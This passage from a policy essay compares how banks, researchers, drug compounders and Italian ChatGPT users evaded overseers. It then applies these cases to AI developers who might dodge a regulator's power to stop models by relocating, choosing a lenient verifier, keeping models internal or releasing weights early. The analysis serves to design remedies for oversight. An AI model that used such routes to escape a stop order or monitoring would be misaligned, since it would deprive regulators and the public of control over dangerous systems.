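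To deal with this, Rezende looked for switches that had nothing to do with a bank's health. Supervisors' fees rise with a bank's size in irregular steps. New York's fee, for example, jumps at $50 million in assets. If a bank moves because its size happens to make another supervisor cheaper, a better rating afterwards is more likely to reflect the new supervisor's leniency. He estimated the chance of a rating of 3 or worse both ways:

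| Switch | Banks that stay | Switchers, simple estimate | Switchers, estimate using fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National to state | 12% | 5% | Almost zero |
| State to national | 13–14% | 4% | Almost zero |

The "almost zero" estimate is hard to take literally. Rezende acknowledges that the larger effect comes mostly from the mathematical form of his second model rather than from the fee data. He also had to apply state fees from 2013 to the whole period. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because it is the same in both models and for both kinds of switch.

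Bank failures support the view that banks that switched supervisors were rated more leniently. Of the banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had stayed. Among banks rated 2, those that had switched were about 50% more likely to fail. If supervisors had rated both groups by the same standard, the failure rates should have been closer. Rezende doesn't claim that switching made banks fail, since riskier banks may have been more eager to switch.

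Leniency may not be the only cause of the better ratings. Silverton Bank moved to a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2. Its new supervisor didn't complete a full inspection until June 2008, and then gave the bank a 5, the worst rating. Silverton failed in 2009. Its last full inspection had been 17 months earlier, although the rules allowed at most 12. Another bank, Vineyard, got a good rating partly because its new supervisor didn't know what the old one had been trying to fix. In both cases, the change of supervisor gave the bank more time, whether or not anyone intended it.

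The study measures how new supervisors treat banks that switch. It doesn't measure why the banks switched, and its method relies on banks that moved partly to save on fees. The best evidence of motive comes from individual cases such as Colonial Bank, which left its national supervisor in 2008. That supervisor was preparing to lower the bank's rating and believed this was why Colonial left. Colonial failed the next year. Switching was uncommon. In Rezende's data, about 1.6% of national banks and 0.3% of state banks switched each year.

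Avoiding a supervisor is worthwhile only if supervisors differ in strictness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) measures this difference in banking. Federal and state supervisors take turns inspecting many state banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months that the bank doesn't choose, so the study could compare how both rated the same bank. Federal inspectors lowered ratings about twice as often as state inspectors. States whose inspectors were more lenient than the federal ones also had more bank failures.

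The banks in that study weren't escaping an overseer, so the study supports only one step of the avoidance claim. It also suggests a remedy, because a bank under this schedule can't avoid the stricter inspector for long. Banks did adjust their books as a federal inspection approached, a practice described in the study as "window dressing". The schedule covers only banks rated 1 or 2, but a legislature could extend it to weaker firms.

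Congress took a more direct approach after the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally bars a bank from switching charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a written agreement with its supervisor over a significant problem, as the *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* explains. The ban doesn't apply to a bank that switches before then, but under guidance from 2009, supervisors are also expected to consult one another before accepting a bank whose current supervisor plans to give it a poor rating, and to keep its old rating after the switch.

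Neither rule stops a healthy bank from switching charters for ordinary business reasons. In *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026), a banking lawyer says more banks are considering a switch, some because they plan to expand into new markets.

### Researchers who seek a second ethics board

In the United States, most medical experiments on people need approval from an ethics board, which can also halt a study later. Many boards belong to hospitals or universities, but others are businesses that charge for each review. In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported that some researchers who disliked one board's decision had gone to another without telling it about the first.

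In March 2002 the FDA suggested requiring researchers to tell each new board about any earlier review. It withdrew the idea in January 2006 after concluding, largely from comments by people in the field, that taking a refused study to another board wasn't common or harmful enough to justify a rule. But a board that doesn't know about an earlier refusal can't report it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that researchers weren't doing this.

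In 2009, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tested three commercial boards for *Human Subjects Research*. It invented a company and a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation, then sent the boards a proposed study of the gel. Two rejected the study as unsafe and one approved it.

Suppose every board had a two-thirds chance of rejecting a dangerous study, as those results suggest, though three boards are too few to judge by. A researcher who could try only one board would win approval a third of the time, while one who could try three in turn, without telling any of them about the others, would win it about 70% of the time. A second reviewer makes approval more likely here because one approval is enough, whereas in the previous section's example a second regulator made a dangerous model more likely to be stopped because either regulator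 could stop it.

GAO's investigators went looking for a board that would approve a bad study and found one, but GAO didn't measure how many real researchers do the same. The rule that the FDA dropped would have cost little and produced the records needed to find out.

### A drug manufacturer with a pharmacy licence

A company can also stay where it is and claim to belong to a category the overseer doesn't control. The New England Compounding Center (NECC) did this with disastrous results, and its case is the closest test of whether the limits of an overseer's power encourage evasion.

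Compounding means mixing a drug to order, for instance for a patient who is allergic to an ingredient in the standard version. States license compounding pharmacies, while the FDA approves and inspects drugs made in factories. In 1997 Congress exempted compounding pharmacies from the federal approval rules if they met certain conditions, including limits on advertising. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits in 2002. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the rest of the provision survived, so for years the FDA's authority over large compounders depended partly on where they were.

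NECC's Massachusetts pharmacy licence required a prescription for each patient, but the company made drugs in large batches and shipped them to clinics across the country. Prosecutors later showed that some of its prescriptions used fake names, including those of celebrities. In 2012 it shipped more than 17,000 vials of a steroid injection from three batches contaminated with mould. Doctors injected the drug near patients' spines, and many of the patients developed meningitis. The outbreak killed 76 people and led the FDA to inspect similar producers.

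The FDA inspected NECC in 2002, a decade before the outbreak, and in December 2006 it warned the company by letter that it was breaking federal drug law. NECC disputed this, and the agency took almost two years to reply. It didn't inspect again before the outbreak. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told Congress in November 2012 that the law was unclear and that compounders regularly challenged the FDA's authority. Republican investigators in the House answered that the agency had enough authority and had failed to use it.

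Both explanations are probably partly true. A clearer law would have removed NECC's best argument and might have made officials more willing to act. But the Massachusetts pharmacy board could have suspended the company's licence at any time, and in 2006 it had settled an earlier case with an agreement that let NECC keep operating. Because NECC was classed as a pharmacy, it was largely outside one overseer's reach and remained under another that was less equipped to inspect a drug factory.

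This case has much better evidence of motive than most, because NECC's managers understood where the legal boundary lay and lied to appear on the right side of it. In 2018 a jury convicted two people who had helped run the company of conspiring to deceive the FDA by presenting it as an ordinary pharmacy. The trial judge threw out the verdicts because the agency's authority had been so uncertain at the time, but an appeals court restored them in 2021.

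NECC was avoiding the whole federal system for drug manufacturers, especially approval and factory standards. The FDA couldn't order most manufacturers to recall a drug either, so the company didn't choose its category to escape a recall order. The case therefore shows that companies can evade strict rules by claiming a category with lenient ones, but it supports the narrower claim about emergency stops only by analogy.

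In 2013 Congress clarified the disputed provision and created a new category for compounders that make drugs in bulk. These compounders register with the FDA, which inspects them under factory standards. Registration is voluntary, but a company that ships in bulk without prescriptions loses its exemption from the approval rules if it doesn't register. The rules that apply therefore depend on what the company does, regardless of how it is licensed.

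### Italians who went around the ChatGPT order

Users can avoid a stop even when the company obeys it. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. It also cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details.

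OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. The block identified users in Italy by their IP addresses, so anyone who used a tool such as a VPN to appear to be elsewhere could still get in. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, also stayed available.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. They also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed similar trends, and found that Italians' searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose significantly, as did their use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

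The data suggest, but don't directly show, that programmers lost ChatGPT, found a way back to it within days and saw their output return to normal. People who searched for a privacy tool may not have used it to reach ChatGPT, and the programmers in the GitHub data may not be the people who searched. Output could also have recovered because programmers switched to another tool or went back to working without one.

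*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed effect on work. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly wrote more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If some people worked better without ChatGPT, the recovery in the first study is weaker evidence that they had regained access to it. The increase in searches and Tor use is still good evidence that many Italians at least tried to regain access.

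Every Italian who got around the block gave OpenAI more data, which the authority had wanted to prevent. But the authority also wanted OpenAI to change its practices, and the workarounds didn't stop that. Losing legal access to a whole country was enough to bring the company to an agreement in four weeks. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data, offering Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

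An order against a dangerous model would be more vulnerable to workarounds. Most Italians who couldn't open ChatGPT had no strong reason to persist, but someone planning a cyberattack would. If a national block keeps out 90% of users but the other 10% include most of the attackers, it prevents little of the harm while still denying the model to most legitimate users. An authority that can make the provider shut down a hosted model everywhere avoids this problem, but usually only the provider's home government can count on the provider to obey such an order.

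### A legal bypass that few patients use

People don't always bypass an overseer when the law lets them. The US Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses get experimental drugs without asking the FDA or an ethics board. Patients must have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial, and the drug must have passed the first stage of human testing. Supporters argued that the FDA was keeping dying patients from their last chance.

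Patients already had a route through the FDA, called expanded access. A 2017 GAO report found that the agency had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 such requests between fiscal years 2012 and 2015. Officials can approve an emergency request by telephone. By contrast, the FDA's yearly summaries of the Right to Try route have listed only a handful of drugs at a time. One source counts requests and the other counts drugs, but the difference in scale is large.

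Patients had little reason to go around an agency that almost always approved their requests. The agency's review still had some value. Scott Gottlieb, then its commissioner, told Congress in 2017 that officials meaningfully changed about a tenth of requests, for example by adjusting the dose or the safety checks.

The numbers may also be low because the drug's manufacturer must agree to supply it under both routes, even though the 2018 law removed the FDA from the decision. Many manufacturers refuse because supplies are short or they fear complicating their trials. They will also usually need the FDA's approval to sell the drug later, which gives them a reason to keep the agency informed. A bypass may therefore attract few users because the overseer is reasonable, because someone else controls the product, or because whoever controls it depends on the overseer for something else.

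### What AI companies could do

An AI company could try any of these moves, but few cases are documented. Even Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India may not have been an attempt to avoid a refusal.

#### Relocation

No frontier developer has publicly said that it moved to another country to escape a power to stop its models. Moving would be harder for such a company than for Uber, which could load its cars onto trucks in a day. It would have to move staff and data centres, or rent computing power abroad, and its home government might require an export licence to send the model weights out of the country.

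Moving also doesn't help much if the law applies wherever a company's customers are. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it is based. A company can avoid the Act by leaving the EU market. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But Meta's dispute at the time was mainly over using Europeans' data for training, not over a power to stop deployed models. Withholding the models also left Europeans without them, so it wasn't a way to serve Europeans beyond a regulator's reach.

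Relocation is more plausible for smaller companies that run copies of other developers' open-weight models. They have less to move, and their customers may not care where the servers are. This is conjecture, but sanctioned ships have similarly moved to less careful registries. The most useful remedies from shipping would be a permanent record that stays with each model when its operator changes, and an agreement among countries to share inspection results.

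#### Choosing a reviewer

A developer that chose its own outside verifier under the FRONTIER Act could also replace it, and the verifier would know that it might lose the client if its report were harsh. No one knows yet whether developers would behave like Colonial Bank, because the system doesn't exist. But legislators could copy the remedies before a scandal occurs. They could assign verifiers in rotation, make each new one read the last one's findings, and forbid a switch while a serious concern is unresolved. These rules would also help a developer with a good reason to change verifiers show that it wasn't hiding anything.

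#### Internal use

A developer could also avoid a power that covers only deployed models by reserving a model for its own staff. The attack on Hugging Face showed that internal use can still endanger outsiders.

Avoidance is much harder to establish, because developers have always used their models internally before release and have commercial reasons to keep a strong research tool from competitors. If a legislature created a power to stop only released models, and developers then kept more of their best models internal, that would be some evidence of avoidance. To detect this change, researchers would need to know how long developers used models internally before the law, and few companies publish this.

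NECC's history suggests defining the emergency power by what a model can do and what it can access. If a rule applies only to "deployment," developers can argue that their activity doesn't count, much as Uber claimed that its self-driving cars weren't autonomous. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by also covering development and internal use. But officials could then interrupt research that poses no danger to outsiders, so they would need stronger evidence about what the model can reach, such as evidence that it is connected to the open internet.

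There is also no documented case of a developer staying just under a compute threshold to escape a stop power. A cluster of models just under a threshold would be suspicious, but it could also result from developers trying to save money by getting the same performance from less computing.

#### Released weights

A developer that expects a stop order could release the model's weights first, so that officials could not fully recall it. No developer is known to have done so for that reason. Companies release weights to attract users, build a reputation and compete with rivals that charge for access. Most would lose a valuable product by giving it away. Such a release is more plausible from a company that is about to fail, or from an employee who believes the public should have the model.

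A ban on releasing weights after notice of an order works only if the developer obeys it. Officials could also require developers to store the weights securely well before any dispute, so that no single person can publish them. This would protect against theft too, which gives developers a reason to accept it.

Users are more likely than developers to turn to released weights after a stop, but there is little public evidence of whether they did so when Claude Fable 5 was suspended. Researchers could look for this in download counts from before, during and after a longer stop, provided they compared them with counts from a period when no model was suspended. New open models attract downloads anyway, so researchers could easily mistake an increase that coincided with a release for avoidance.
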